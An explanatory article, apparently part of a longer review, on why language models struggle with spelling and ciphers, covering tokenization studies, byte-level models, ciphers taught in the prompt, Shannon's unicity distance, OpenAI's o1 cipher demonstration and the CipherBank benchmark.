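For arithmetic, Zheng and colleagues regrouped digits instead of separating them all. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of long numbers in threes from the left, so 1000000 becomes 100, 000, 0. Grouping from the right gives 1, 000, 000, which lines up the place values of two numbers being added. This raised Llama's score on 10-digit sums from 36.5% to 70.2%, so the tokenizer had clearly caused many of the errors. Neither grouping shows the model every digit separately, so the improvement came from grouping the digits in a way that suits addition.

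### Rebuilding words from letters

Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, may have found why single letters help so little. They fed three models multiple-choice science and common-sense questions one character at a time and looked for the ordinary tokens of the question inside the network. At every layer they compared the hidden state of each character with all the embeddings in the table and kept the five best-matching tokens. If *T* is the set of ordinary tokens in the question and *P* is the set of all tokens kept at that layer, then

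recovery score = |*T* ∩ *P*| / |*T*|

The table gives the range over four sets of questions, using each model's best layer.

| Model | Recovery score | Accuracy lost with single characters |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 96–97% | 4–8 points |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 51–55% | 2–9 points |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 56–71% | 31–36 points |

To test whether the models need these rebuilt words, Yang and colleagues removed them. Each token has a direction *w* in the space of hidden states, which the model uses when it outputs that token. They subtracted this direction from the hidden states *h* of the token's own letters, from a chosen layer to the end of the network:

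*h* ← *h* − (*h* · *w*)*w*

Accuracy fell sharply when the removal started in the early layers where words first appeared, and barely fell when it started in late layers. Starting early also alters more layers, which could explain some of the difference.

A second, more specific intervention stopped the letters of a word from exchanging information through attention. When this was done only to the six letters of "France" in the question "What is the capital of France?", the probability of "Paris" dropped from 0.9998 to 0.18, with Rome at 0.17 and Berlin at 0.12. The model still treated the question as one about capitals but could no longer reliably identify the country.

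So the models mostly turn letters back into words and then work with the words. The recovery score is only a rough measure of this, since Qwen recovered fewer tokens than Llama but lost far less accuracy. But if a model given s, t, r, a, w, b, e, r, r, y soon rebuilds "strawberry", its later layers may have little more access to the letters than if it had been given the whole word. A small gain from spacing letters out is therefore weak evidence that tokenization is harmless.

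Yang and colleagues tested only English, but their result also matters for ciphers. "Fgenjoreel", the rot-13 form of "strawberry", contains no word for the model to rebuild. Ciphertext occasionally does contain a word, but the wrong one, as when "green" becomes "terra". The process that makes single letters readable in English can therefore help with ciphertext only after the model has decoded it. A model that answers without writing out the decoded text would have to shift the letters before the layers that assemble words, or shift them later and have fewer layers left to use the meaning. Writing it out first avoids this problem because the plaintext goes back into the network as ordinary text.

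The same process may explain why GPT-4 tended to correct errors in common words and introduce errors into improbable ones when it joined decoded letters into a final answer.

### Teaching spelling during training

Researchers can train models to know more about their tokens instead of changing the input. Sims and colleagues randomly split some tokens into smaller ones during training, so "example" might appear as "exam" and "ple" in one place and as different pieces in another. By default, they attempt one split for every ten tokens in the text. These splits add to the accidental variation that tokenizers already produce.

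They trained several versions of a 50-million-parameter model and fine-tuned each on questions about four words, such as which one is longest or has the most n's. The version trained with random splits soon answered almost all of them correctly, while the version trained normally never reached high accuracy. A third version, trained with BPE-dropout, an older method that randomly skips some of the tokenizer's merges, came in between. The random splits didn't reduce performance on ordinary language benchmarks. GPT-2 became much better at the questions after 7,000 further training steps with split tokens, while the same number of ordinary steps had no effect.

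The fine-tuning used normal tokenization for every version, which hid the letters equally from all the models. They differed only in what they had learned about their tokens beforehand. This is good evidence that poor knowledge of spelling can limit a small model. It is weaker evidence about GPT-4, which spelled 99.9% of single-token words correctly in 2023.

Rabe and colleagues built the spelling into the embedding itself. If token *t* consists of the bytes *b*₁, *b*₂ and so on (in English, one byte per letter), the new embedding is

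*e*(*t*) = ½ [ *e*_token(*t*) + (1/*α*) Σ *R*ᵢ *e*_byte(*b*ᵢ) ]

The sum runs over the first 16 bytes. *R*ᵢ rotates each byte's vector by an amount that depends on the byte's position in the token, so "tea" and "eat" get different sums. *α* keeps the two parts about equal in size. The network after the embedding stays the same.

The researchers trained models with and without this change on the same data. In their largest pair, with about 900 million parameters, accuracy at counting a letter rose from 12.6% to 27.4%, and accuracy at naming the letter in a given position rose from 10.3% to 16.2%. Both models scored 0% at reversing a word and repeated it forwards, writing "wheat" where the answer was "taehw". The letter information helped most with counting, which only requires adding up letters, and not at all with reversal, which requires rearranging them. Even with this information, the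 models got most answers wrong, so a lack of letter information was not their only limitation.

The new embeddings also made training more efficient in general, saving the equivalent of about 8% of the computation. As a check, Rabe and colleagues gave each token the spelling of a random other token. The test loss (a measure of prediction error) fell from 2.912 to 2.901 with these random spellings and to 2.897 with the correct ones, so about three quarters of the improvement came without correct letter information. The 8% saving is therefore weak evidence of how much hidden letters hurt ordinary language modelling.

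### Models that read bytes

The most direct way to make spelling visible to a model is to remove the tokens. A byte-level model reads and writes one byte at a time, so each English letter is always a separate unit. This makes sequences much longer, so many designs group the bytes into word-like units for the middle layers and return to bytes at the end.

In *Toppling the Hierarchy in Byte-level Language Modeling*, Edman and Fraser (2026) trained byte-level models with and without such grouping, along with an ordinary token model, on the same 4 billion words. They then trained the models further, either on CUTE questions alone or on general text with 1% CUTE questions mixed in. These are the CUTE scores of three of their 24-layer models.

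| Model | After CUTE practice alone | After mixed practice |
|---|---|---|
| Bytes throughout | 97.5% | 55.8% |
| Bytes, with 18 word-level layers | 92.0% | 17.8% |
| Ordinary tokens | 46.4% | 33.1% |

After concentrated practice on the same 500 examples of each task, the token model got less than half as many answers right as the model with access to letters. Hiding the spelling inside tokens was a serious limit for these small models.

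After mixed practice (right-hand column), the model that read bytes throughout spelled out only 73% of words correctly, inserted letters correctly 34% of the time and swapped them correctly 25% of the time. It received every letter separately, so its mistakes can't have come from tokens, and it simply hadn't learned the tasks well enough. The model with word-level layers also received every letter, but it did worse than the token model. Byte input seems to help only if enough of the network can keep comparing individual letters, and Edman and Fraser's other tests indicate that attention between letters matters most.

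Larger byte models have similar weaknesses. *From Bytes to Ideas* (2025) compared a byte-level model with a 7.5-billion-parameter token model. The byte model was better at spelling words (97% against 92%) and at combining spelled-out letters back into words (92% against 81%). But it inserted letters correctly only 8% of the time, against 10% for the token model, and both swapped letters correctly about 2% of the time.

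Edman and Fraser also report that several ordinary models score close to 100% on letter tasks in Amharic, although they saw very little Amharic in training. Their tokenizers have few or no merged tokens for the Amharic script, so the models read it in small pieces. This fits the tokenization explanation, but the models' unfamiliarity with Amharic could also contribute, because a model that barely knows a language has few likely words to write by mistake. Ciphertext also breaks into short tokens and contains few familiar words, but the plaintext that the model has to produce consists of familiar words in longer tokens.

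### Bytes and written reasoning together

Zhang and colleagues tested both explanations on one large model. They cut the vocabulary of Qwen3.8-27B from 248,320 entries to 384, keeping the 256 single bytes and some special symbols, and left the rest of the network unchanged. Then they trained it further until it could read and write bytes. They gave the original model and the byte version letter tasks with and without written reasoning.

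| Task | Tokens, no reasoning | Bytes, no reasoning | Tokens, reasoning | Bytes, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CUTE, average | 75.2% | 84.0% | 89.4% | 91.2% |
| Inserting letters in English words | 21.2% | 44.2% | 85% | 95% |
| Swapping Chinese characters | 13.0% | 50.5% | 84% | 98% |
| Reversing Chinese text | 6.0% | 25.5% | 59% | 93% |

On each line, written reasoning helped the token model more than replacing tokens with bytes did. Written reasoning both separates the letters and breaks the task into smaller steps. In the test of inserting letters, the byte model already had separate letters, yet written reasoning raised its score from 44% to 95%, so most of that gain must have come from the smaller steps. A large improvement from written reasoning therefore doesn't, by itself, show that tokenization caused a failure.

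Tokenization still affected performance. Without reasoning, the byte model scored twice as high as the token model at inserting letters. Even with reasoning, the token model reversed Chinese text correctly only 59% of the time, compared with 93% for the byte model. Reversal is a simple transposition cipher, so even models that can reason at length may still have trouble with ciphers that rearrange text, because tokens hide the boundaries between characters.

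The comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of tokenization, because the byte version had extra training, including on a dictionary of 12,126 Chinese characters. The extra training may explain why it gained more in Chinese than in English. If tokenization were the only cause, the gain should be larger in English, where tokens hide more of the spelling. About 64% of the original model's tokens in Chinese text were already single characters, whereas the byte version has to assemble each character from three bytes.

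The CUTE averages with reasoning also understate what both versions can do. On deleting a word from a sentence, the token model scored 97% without reasoning and 64% with it, because 36 of its 100 answers hit the length limit. The byte version dropped from 96% to 56% for the same reason. The byte version also wrote English at about a fifth of the token model's speed on the same hardware, which is a large slowdown to accept for better letter skills when written reasoning provides most of the benefit.

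## Codes taught only in the prompt

Even a model that received every letter separately would have to learn any code it hadn't met in training. Rot-13 and base64 are common on the web, so a tester can't easily tell how much a model learned about them before it received the prompt. Researchers can avoid this problem by drawing a new substitution table at random. There are about 4 × 10²⁶ ways to assign replacements to the 26 letters, so the new table almost certainly appears in no training data and the model has to learn it from the prompt.

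Even when a code is new to a model, the text underneath is more familiar. If half the words of a review are still in plain English, the model can often guess whether the reviewer was pleased without learning any of the code. A good test has to subtract the score a model could get by guessing this way.

### Swapping letters and swapping tokens

A letter-level code breaks words into unfamiliar fragments, so the model has to handle the spelling and the code at once. A token-level code replaces whole tokens with other tokens, such as "great" with "lamp", so the model only has to learn which token stands for which.

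In one respect, a code that substitutes tokens is harder to learn from a prompt than one that substitutes letters, because its table is much larger. A paragraph of ciphertext shows most of the 26 entries in a letter table several times, but only a few of the entries in a token table, which can have more than 100,000.

A replacement word such as "lamp" also has its own meaning, unlike a string such as "phhw". *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing* (2026) replaced the terms in game rules and asked models to work out the state of a game several steps later. Accuracy fell only mildly on average. Random strings lowered it least and real dictionary words most, probably because the words' usual meanings conflicted with the rules.

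Conflicts of this kind cause errors even when the prompt states the new meanings. Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics*, gave 11 models small programs and formal rules for running them. In one version, they swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that + subtracted and − added. The best models predicted the final result correctly up to 90% of the time under the normal rules, but accuracy fell by as much as 40 to 60 percentage points when the researchers changed the meanings and made the programs more complex. Tokenization can't explain the losses on the swapped symbols, because those programs contain the same number of tokens as the originals.

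A model may also use a new meaning and then go back to the old one. Goworek and Dubossarsky (2026), in *Lexical Redefinition Reveals Context-Sensitive Instruction Following*, told Qwen2.5-14B to interpret one word as another, for 870 pairs of words. For example, if "letter" now means "mouse", the model should write that the cat chased a small gray letter. On average, the probability of the redefined word rose from 0% to 59%, while that of the normal word fell from 18% to 2%. But one later sentence that used "mouse" in the ordinary way made "mouse" the preferred answer again.

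### Reversible and irreversible mappings

The prompts in these tests included the rule. In *ICL CIPHERS*, Fang, Mishra and colleagues (2025) instead had models work it out from examples. They replaced some of the tokens in four existing data sets and gave each model a series of solved examples followed by a new item in the same code. Their prompts contained no instructions and no mention of a code.

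Each prompt had two versions. In the reversible version, each chosen token always gets the same replacement, and no two tokens share a replacement. In the irreversible version, a chosen token gets a new random replacement every time it occurs.

In a toy example with four tokens (great, dull, lamp and river), the reversible mapping turns "great" into "lamp", "lamp" into "dull", "dull" into "river" and "river" into "great". The irreversible mapping draws from the same four tokens at random.

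| Original | Answer | Reversible | Irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| a great story | positive | a lamp story | a river story |
| great songs | positive | lamp songs | dull songs |
| a dull story | negative | a river story | a lamp story |
| a dull plot | negative | a river plot | a river plot |
| the cast is great | ? | the cast is lamp | the cast is lamp |

In the reversible column, "lamp" always stands for "great", so the last answer should be positive. In the irreversible column, "river" stands for "great" in one line and "dull" in another, and the "lamp" in the last line could stand for anything.

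Suppose *h* is the rule that gives the right answer for plain text and *c* is the reversible mapping. Then a rule for the enciphered text *x* also exists:

*g*(*x*) = *h*(*c*⁻¹(*x*))

The irreversible version has no *c*⁻¹, so no amount of learning can recover the original. But it replaces the same tokens and leaves the same English words visible, which means that it offers the same material for guessing. The difference between the two therefore measures how much the model gained from the code's consistency:

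learning = accuracy with the reversible mapping − accuracy with the irreversible mapping

Fang and colleagues made the comparison fairer by swapping tokens only with others of similar frequency, since models handle common tokens better. They also made the task more feasible by favouring examples that showed the test item's replaced tokens in use.

The results look stranger than the toy example. One film review, about something sent back to the tailor for major alterations, became "been sc Mil Swift the Inch for pen Venezuela Moody". "Swift" stands for "to" and "Venezuela" for "major", and both appear again in other reviews. Because the code replaces tokens rather than whole words, it can change only part of a longer word. For example, the director's name "nolan" became "implementedolan".

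### A small gap

In SST-2 and Amazon, the model decides whether a review is positive or negative. In HellaSwag it picks the best of four endings to a passage, and in WinoGrande it picks which of two nouns fits a gap. The table gives accuracy with 20 examples, first with the irreversible mapping and then with the reversible one.

| Data set (vocabulary replaced) | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | OLMo 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
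|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (50%) | 58.3 → 63.1 | 69.0 → 73.5 | 67.7 → 72.7 | 70.5 → 74.2 |
| Amazon (60%) | 64.7 → 72.3 | 72.6 → 77.9 | 77.2 → 80.2 | 80.8 → 85.0 |
| HellaSwag (30%) | 29.7 → 31.9 | 52.8 → 62.3 | 25.9 → 26.1 | 37.1 → 36.6 |
| WinoGrande (10%) | 53.7 → 55.5 | 61.3 → 62.5 | 53.4 → 53.1 | 63.5 → 63.5 |

The reversible mapping gave higher accuracy in 13 of the 16 cases, and its average across all 16 was 3.3 points higher. The other two models were a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained to follow instructions and the much larger Llama 3.1 70B. Both scored higher than the base 8B model on both mappings, but the gap between the mappings stayed about the same.

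Some of the cells had little room for a gap. OLMo scored close to the 25% expected from guessing on HellaSwag, and on WinoGrande the code changed only a tenth of the vocabulary. For Llama on the Amazon reviews, the gap was largest when around 40% to 60% of tokens were replaced, and above 70% even the reversible version became nearly impossible.

Fang and colleagues argue that the consistency of the gain matters more than its size, because the code makes the tasks much harder. A consistent gain is reasonable evidence that the models learn something, but it is a poor reason to expect them to read a message in such a code.

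### Using a code without decoding it

Consistent substitution can help a model even if it doesn't recover the original words. In the Amazon sample, "disappointed" became "instance". A model that sees "instance" in several negative reviews can treat it as a sign of a negative review without connecting it to "disappointed". Choosing examples that share tokens with the test item makes this easier. The toy example has the same weakness, since "lamp" appears only in positive reviews.

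HellaSwag's answers are option numbers, so this shortcut shouldn't work there, but a model could instead favour endings that repeat words from the passage. In one published item, "piano" became "titled" in the passage and in two of the four endings. Only the reversible mapping preserves that repetition, which may account for part of Qwen's 9.5-point gain.

For more direct evidence of decoding, Fang and colleagues looked inside Llama 3.1 8B with the logit lens. They replaced 30 common words in Amazon reviews with 30 others and examined the model's predictions just before each replaced word. At every layer they calculated

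rank difference = rank of the original word − rank of its replacement

The most likely word has rank 1, so a positive difference means the model favours the replacement. With the reversible mapping, the difference moved from negative to positive in the deeper layers as the model saw more occurrences. With the irreversible mapping, the difference showed no trend. The paper describes the trends as weak but takes them as a sign that the model was starting to understand the cipher.

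Simple repetition could produce the same pattern. By the later occurrences, the replacement has appeared many times in the prompt, and models become more likely to write words they have just seen. In their own test, Goworek and Dubossarsky found that mentioning a word in the instruction raised its probability even in sentences where it made no sense. A better control would check whether the replacement also becomes more likely in places where the original word wouldn't fit. The test also measures how well the model predicts the next code word, which is closer to writing in the code than to reading it.

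### Real languages in disguise

In *RASHID*, Bafna, Shim and colleagues (2026) enciphered whole languages to study how well models can learn a new language from a prompt. Researchers usually study this with very rare languages, which have few texts and few speakers who can check a translation. An enciphered version of French is just as unfamiliar on the surface, but anyone can decode the model's output into French and judge it.

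Their cipher replaces individual letters. For each of ten languages, they shuffled the vowels among themselves and the consonants among themselves, so that the words still look pronounceable. They applied the same substitution table to everything in the prompt. "Ceci est une phrase d'exemple" ("This is an example sentence") became "Qâqi âlz ùsâ nyfélâ h'âjâxnrâ". They presented the result in the prompt as a newly discovered language with an invented name, in this case Gerestal.

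GPT-5.1 had to translate paragraphs between these languages and English. Bafna and colleagues added materials one at a time:

- dictionary entries for the words in the text, including near matches
- three translated examples that resembled the text
- entries for the base forms of inflected words
- grammatical labels for each word, such as tense and number
- a short description of the language's word order and grammar

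Every prompt also listed the names of people and places, which a reader would recognise in a real foreign language.

Translation into English improved with more materials but remained poor. One scoring method has a language model list the errors in a translation and deduct up to 25 points, and a single critical error is enough to deduct all 25. With all the materials, only 11.9% of translations into English and 1% of translations from English avoided the worst possible score.

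Many failures came from the materials the model was given. German "parasoziale" (parasocial) became "paranoid" because the dictionary search had returned a similar-looking but unrelated word. Other failures came from translating word by word. The model's translation of "in other words" decoded to "Dedans autre mots", roughly "inside other words", where a French speaker would say "autrement dit". GPT-5.1 could often work out a plausible English sentence from the meanings of individual words, but writing in the enciphered language required grammar that the prompt barely described.

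Bafna and colleagues also gave the model multiple-choice questions in the enciphered languages. It did better when it translated the questions into English before answering. This fits the earlier report that GPT-4o added numbers much less accurately when it worked entirely in base64.

### An instruction to break the cipher

A model might do well on such a test by working out, without saying so, that Gerestal is enciphered French. To check, Bafna and colleagues told GPT-5.1 to try this approach on 150 texts in five of the languages. It had to guess the original language and the type of cipher, recover the original text and then translate it.

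GPT-5.1 consistently mistook enciphered Hindi, Telugu, Turkish and French for English. It often identified Polish correctly, but even then its attempts to recover the original text were close to random. Often it just translated the dictionary's English meanings into the language it had guessed. These are the average scores for the final English translation on chrF, which measures overlap in short runs of characters on a scale of 0 to 100.

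| What GPT-5.1 received | Ordinary instruction | Instruction to decipher first |
|---|---|---|
| Enciphered text without the materials | 26 | 23 |
| Enciphered text with all the materials | 42 | 36 |
| Original language, not enciphered | 61 | – |

A score of 26 shows almost no success here, because the translations that received it were unrelated to the text. Measured from that baseline, the materials brought GPT-5.1 slightly less than halfway to its score on the original languages. Trying to decipher the text first made the results worse.

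The prompt contained enough information to do better. The standard prompt for enciphered Spanish describes it as a "newly discovered Romance language" and lists "ñi" as "my" and "golñífó" as "brother". A solver who suspects Spanish can match these with "mi" and "hermano", which gives eight letters of the table. The word "difó", listed as "came", then reads "?ino" and must be "vino". So the failure came from missing the right guess or not following it up, rather than from too little ciphertext.

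Bafna and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.1 almost certainly wasn't breaking the cipher when it translated under the ordinary instruction. Their test is good evidence of that for this model and these prompts, but weaker evidence about what a model could do with more reasoning or with a program to test its guesses.

### Recognising a language and learning one

Shuffling a language's own letters doesn't hide it completely, because the set of accented letters stays the same. Zhang, Aycock and Miyao (2026), in *Typological Feature Induction as a Benchmark for Inductive Metalinguistic Reasoning*, found that 87% of the Latin-alphabet languages they tested have a unique set of these letters. This may be how GPT-5.1 recognized Polish, whose enciphered form is still full of ł, ą and ę.

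They built a stronger cipher that changes letters and accents separately, and used it to test how models handle a language they can't recognise. Each model received sentence pairs in English and an unnamed language, then a question about that language's grammar, such as whether numbers come before nouns.

Without the cipher, the models mostly relied on recognizing the language. From 16 pairs of sentences, Gemma 4 could name 66% of the 195 languages, Qwen3.6 59% and GPT-5.6 Luna 80%. With up to 128 pairs, shuffling the unnamed language's sentences so that they no longer matched the English ones barely changed Gemma's and Qwen's accuracy on the grammar questions, though both models still quoted the mismatched pairs as evidence.

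The cipher reduced recognition to almost zero, and the English sentences began to matter. With 128 pairs, the same shuffling now lowered Gemma's score by 5.3 points and Qwen's by 6.1. Much of this apparent learning came from treating the unknown language as if it worked like English. When Japanese, which puts its verbs last, replaced English, Gemma classified 74% of the languages without that order as having it, compared with 15% when it had no translations.

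Here too, the model does better with matched examples without learning what they seem to teach. For 62% of the questions, the right answer is the same in English as in the unknown language, so copying English grammar often works.

How much a cipher lowers a model's performance also depends on how well the model already knew the language. *Understanding In-Context Machine Translation for Low-Resource Languages* (2025) reports only a small loss for most models after the researchers enciphered Manchu, which is rare in training data. The models had relied mostly on the dictionary and examples in the prompt, which the researchers enciphered in the same way. Jeong, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ConlangBench*, found something similar with existing invented languages. Word lists raised Qwen3.5-9B's translation scores by 9.8 points for languages with made-up vocabularies, such as Klingon, but by only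 5.1 for those that borrow from natural languages, such as Interlingua.

### More examples and newer models

More examples help in some tests but not others. In *ICL Ciphers*, going from 5 to 50 examples widened Llama 3.1 8B's gap from 4.7 to 10.1 points on Amazon reviews and from 2.6 to 6.5 on SST-2, but narrowed it from 2.5 to 0.8 on HellaSwag. In the grammar test, eight times as many sentence pairs raised accuracy on enciphered languages by only 2 to 3 points. A dictionary with better coverage can help more than extra examples. When Bafna and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 a dictionary that covered nearly every word form, its translations from enciphered German improved by more than 10 points on a measure of meaning, but still scored well below its translations from ordinary German.

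Reasoning seems to help more than model size. In *LINGOLY-TOO*, Khouja, Yang and colleagues (2026) enciphered 82 puzzles from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, a competition for school students. Each puzzle gives enough translated words to work out the rules of a language, and the cipher preserves any patterns the solution needs. In Turkish, for example, the ending that means "without" changes with the vowel before it, so the cipher had to keep the vowels in matching pairs. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 13% on a low reasoning setting and 31% on a high one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 30% without extended reasoning and 44% with it.

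The best models still scored lower when they couldn't recognise the language. The top score was about 59% on the original puzzles and 48%, by GPT-5, on the enciphered versions. Among 172 people who tried either the original or the enciphered version of six fairly easy puzzles, performance was 5.7% lower on the enciphered version. Some of the models' loss may likewise come from the odd spelling rather than from missing knowledge, though the comparison is rough because the models faced all 82 puzzles.

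By August 2026, the best models in GardenBench could apply unfamiliar cipher formulas to short words almost perfectly. But an affine rule is only two numbers, which the prompt states, while a token-level code or a new language has thousands of entries, many of which the model has to infer from a few uses. *ICL Ciphers* tested models only up to Llama 3.1 70B, *RASHID* up to GPT-5.1 and *LINGOLY-TOO* up to GPT-5, so their scores may understate what the leading models of late 2026 can learn from a prompt. Programs could also help, since, as Zhang and colleagues point out, much of the work is mechanical, such as matching words across sentences and counting word orders.

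## Decrypting without being given the key

The prompt for enciphered Spanish contained enough clues to start breaking the cipher, but GPT-5.1 never managed to do so. Breaking a cipher requires searching for possible keys and testing which one produces sensible text. The search may never reach the right key, and the test can fail on a short ciphertext because several keys may produce sensible text.

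The rot-3 message "phhw dw qrrq" is short enough to decrypt by hand. A solver who knows that it uses a shift cipher, but not the size of the shift, can try all 25. For "phhw", moving back 3 places gives "meet", moving back 19 gives "wood", and the other 23 shifts give non-words such as "qiix" and "tlla". The solver can then rule out 19 because it turns the next word, "dw", into "kd", while 3 turns it into "at". The preference for likely text that made GPT-4 change "owl" to "own" is useful here because it helps a solver recognize "meet at" as the right answer and stop.

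### How much ciphertext is enough

In *Communication theory of secrecy systems* (1949), Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Labs, worked out how long a ciphertext has to be for someone to decrypt it without the key. A letter picked at random from the alphabet carries log₂ 26, or about 4.7 bits of information. A letter of ordinary English carries only about 1.5 bits by a common estimate, because spelling, grammar and meaning make it fairly predictable. The difference, about 3.2 bits per letter, is the redundancy of English, *D*.

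A wrong key usually produces something close to random letters, and every further letter is another chance for this to show. If *H* is the entropy of the key (log₂ of the number of equally likely keys), then after *n* letters

expected number of wrong keys that still give sensible text ≈ 2^(*H* − *nD*)

At 3.2 bits, each letter eliminates roughly eight out of nine of the wrong keys that are left. The unicity distance is the length at which only about one key still gives sensible text:

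*U* = *H* / *D*

| Cipher | Possible keys | Key entropy | Unicity distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift cipher | 26 | 4.7 bits | about 2 letters |
| Vigenère, nine random key letters | 5 × 10¹² | 42.3 bits | about 13 letters |
| Simple substitution (any letter for any other) | 26! ≈ 4 × 10²⁶ | 88.4 bits | about 28 letters |
| Modern cipher with a 128-bit key | 3 × 10³⁸ | 128 bits | about 40 letters |

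These are averages, and they are too low for very short texts. The four-letter "Phhw" still has two readings. English only reaches its full redundancy over longer stretches, because two or three letters can't break many spelling rules. Shannon worked through a shift cipher whose plaintext began "creas" (from "increases"). Four readings were still fairly likely after three letters, two after four, and only the right one after five. For simple substitution, he found that 30 letters nearly always have a single solution, while 20 usually have several.

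No solver can get around this limit, however long it reasons. Below the unicity distance, a confident decryption is partly a guess.

Above that length, the right answer can be identified but may still be hard to find. A substitution cipher has 4 × 10²⁶ possible tables, too many to try one by one. People instead start from clues, such as the most common letters and the shortest words, fill in part of the table, and change it when no words appear. This works because a partly correct table gives partly readable text. With a good modern cipher, a key that is wrong in one bit gives gibberish, so a solver can't tell that it is nearly right. Forty letters are enough in principle to determine a 128-bit key, but searching for it is infeasible.

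### OpenAI's demonstration of September 2024

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, which announced o1 on September 12, 2024, included the full, normally hidden reasoning of an early version, o1-preview, on a few problems. In one of them, a cipher, the prompt gave `oyfjdnisdr rtqwainr acxz mynzbhhx` as the code for "Think step by step" and asked for the meaning of `oyekaijzdf aaptcg suaokybhai ouow aqht mynznvaatzacdfoulxxz`.

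The model first counted letters and found that each coded word was exactly twice as long as the plain one. It then went through several possible rules.

| Guess | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Keep every other letter | `oyfjdnisdr` gives o, f, d, i, d | Not "think" |
| Add the two letters of a pair | o + y = 15 + 25 = 40 | T is 20 |
| Subtract them | 25 − 15 = 10 | T is 20 |
| Add them and wrap around at 26 | 40 − 26 = 14, which is N | Not T |
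| Average them | 40 / 2 = 20 | T |

Just before the last guess, the model had found that T is midway between o and y in the alphabet, five places from each. That pair alone is weak evidence for an averaging rule, because moving five places past the first letter also turns "oy" into T. The second pair, "fj", must decode to h, which fits averaging, since f is letter 6, j is letter 10 and h is letter 8. Moving five places past f would give k. The model then checked the averaging rule on all 15 pairs. A rule that fitted by luck would have had about a 1 in 26 chance of passing each new check.

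Memorizing the pairs wouldn't have been enough, because T appears in the example as "oy", "qw" and "nz", but in the new message it also appears as "su", a pair that isn't in the example.

The model nearly failed on the last word. It counted 22 letters and tried to split them into 11 pairs, but one letter was always left over. After several attempts, one of which dropped an x, it numbered the letters one by one and found 20. The message was "There are three R's in strawberry".

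The chat model that OpenAI showed alongside o1-preview split the text into six groups and then asked for more rules. The contrast illustrates how written reasoning helps, since a model can write down a guess, test it and try another if it fails. But OpenAI chose the example, so it doesn't show how often o1-preview would succeed. OpenAI has since retired o1-preview from its service for developers.

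### CipherBank

CipherBank, published in April 2025, measured success rates on problems of this kind. Li and colleagues took 262 invented records, such as passport details and police reports, and enciphered each one in nine ways. Each prompt gave three solved examples and an instruction to think step by step. The models dated from 2024 and January 2025.

Solved examples give a model nearly all the information it needs to decrypt. One letter paired with its encrypted form is enough to determine a shift, and the three records reveal almost all of the other rules. Models therefore fail on CipherBank because they don't find the rule or don't apply it correctly.

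The table gives exact-match scores. The last column is from the rerun in which the prompt also explained the cipher. For most of the nine ciphers, the explanation included the complete rule.

| Cipher | "Peter" becomes | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | o1 | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1, cipher explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rot-13 | Crgre | 83% | 60% | 73% | 88% |
| Atbash | Kvgvi | 75% | 79% | 59% | 87% |
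| Polybius (row and column in a grid) | 34 15 42 15 36 | 73% | 79% | 44% | 73% |
| Vigenère | Pgeet | 2% | 7% | 0% | 1% |
| Reversal of the whole text | reteP | 64% | 15% | 11% | 47% |
| Swapping neighbouring characters | ePetr | 7% | 32% | 0% | 75% |
| Each letter becomes its two neighbours | OQdfsudfqs | 5% | 50% | 24% | 73% |
| Letters trade places in pairs (b with c, d with e) | Qduds | 58% | 12% | 13% | 74% |
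| First three letters of each word move to its end | erPet | 39% | 30% | 8% | 2% |
| Average | | 45% | 41% | 26% | 58% |

The better version of GPT-4o averaged 9%, and the Llama, Qwen and Mixtral chat models all scored below 1%. The cipher that replaces each letter with its two neighbours is similar to the puzzle in OpenAI's 2024 demonstration, but simpler. o1 solved half of those problems, o1-mini solved 3% and GPT-4o solved almost none, which suggests that o1 could do what OpenAI demonstrated, but not reliably.

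DeepSeek-R1 gained most from being given the rule when the cipher swapped adjacent characters. It solved one of 262 texts from examples alone and three quarters of them with the rule, so it could swap characters but hadn't worked out from the examples that this was the cipher. The swaps include spaces ("Peter was born" becomes "ePet raw sobnr"), which probably disguises the pattern.

The one clear drop came from a faulty explanation. The prompt described the cipher in the second-to-last row as a Caesar cipher applied to each word, but that cipher only rearranges the letters within each word. DeepSeek-R1's score fell from 8% to 2%, presumably because it relied on the description rather than the examples.

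Every model scored near zero on Vigenère, even with the explanation. The printed examples use the keyword ACL, which means shifts of 0, 2 and 11 in turn. These shifts can be worked out from three letters, since "Nam" becomes "Ncx". But this version moves to the next shift at every character, including spaces, punctuation and digits, while textbook versions usually move on only at letters. A model that recognised Vigenère and used the textbook method would get the first word right and then start applying the wrong shifts. The near-zero scores are partly a result of this difference, which the explanation didn't mention, though a careful solver could have found it in the examples.

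### What the wrong answers looked like

Li and colleagues sorted the errors of six models into types, and many weren't failures to break the cipher. For example, when the correct plaintext was "Ledia, an American, resides in Los Angeles.", one model returned "Name: Ledia; Nationality: American; Address: Los Angeles". It had decrypted the message but rewritten it in the format of the solved examples, which were labelled records.

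This explains much of the strange result for reversal, where the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 11% and the non-reasoning DeepSeek-V3 scored 28%. Of DeepSeek-R1's errors on reversed text, 45% were rearrangements that kept the meaning. Counting those as correct, it recovered the meaning of about half of the reversed messages. Li and colleagues instead suggest that reasoning models overthink simple tasks.

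In their figures for individual ciphers, "reasoning failures" make up about 34% of the three reasoning models' errors and 42% of the three chat models' errors, averaged over the nine ciphers, although they report that reasoning models had the higher share. o1 does fit their description on rot-13, where 44% of its errors were of this type.

All six models had trouble with names, which accounted for 79% of Claude's errors on Atbash. "Ledia" became "Learn", and "Jane Doe" became "John Doe". A model can use context to correct a wrong letter in "resides" but not in an unusual name. In another case, a model changed a sergeant in the homicide department to a manager in finance but got the ID number right because the cipher had left digits unchanged.

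Three further tests show how much the models relied on such guessing:

- Li and colleagues took 40 very predictable records and added typing errors and odd formatting, such as "Card Numbr". Claude's score fell from 59% to 25% and DeepSeek-R1's from 39% to 10%.
- When they enciphered the digits too, Claude fell from 65% to 25% on the five ciphers affected, and GPT-4o fell from 9% to zero. Digits are hard to guess, and some follow a different rule from the letters. Rot-13 moves a digit 13 places around a circle of ten, so 0 becomes 3.
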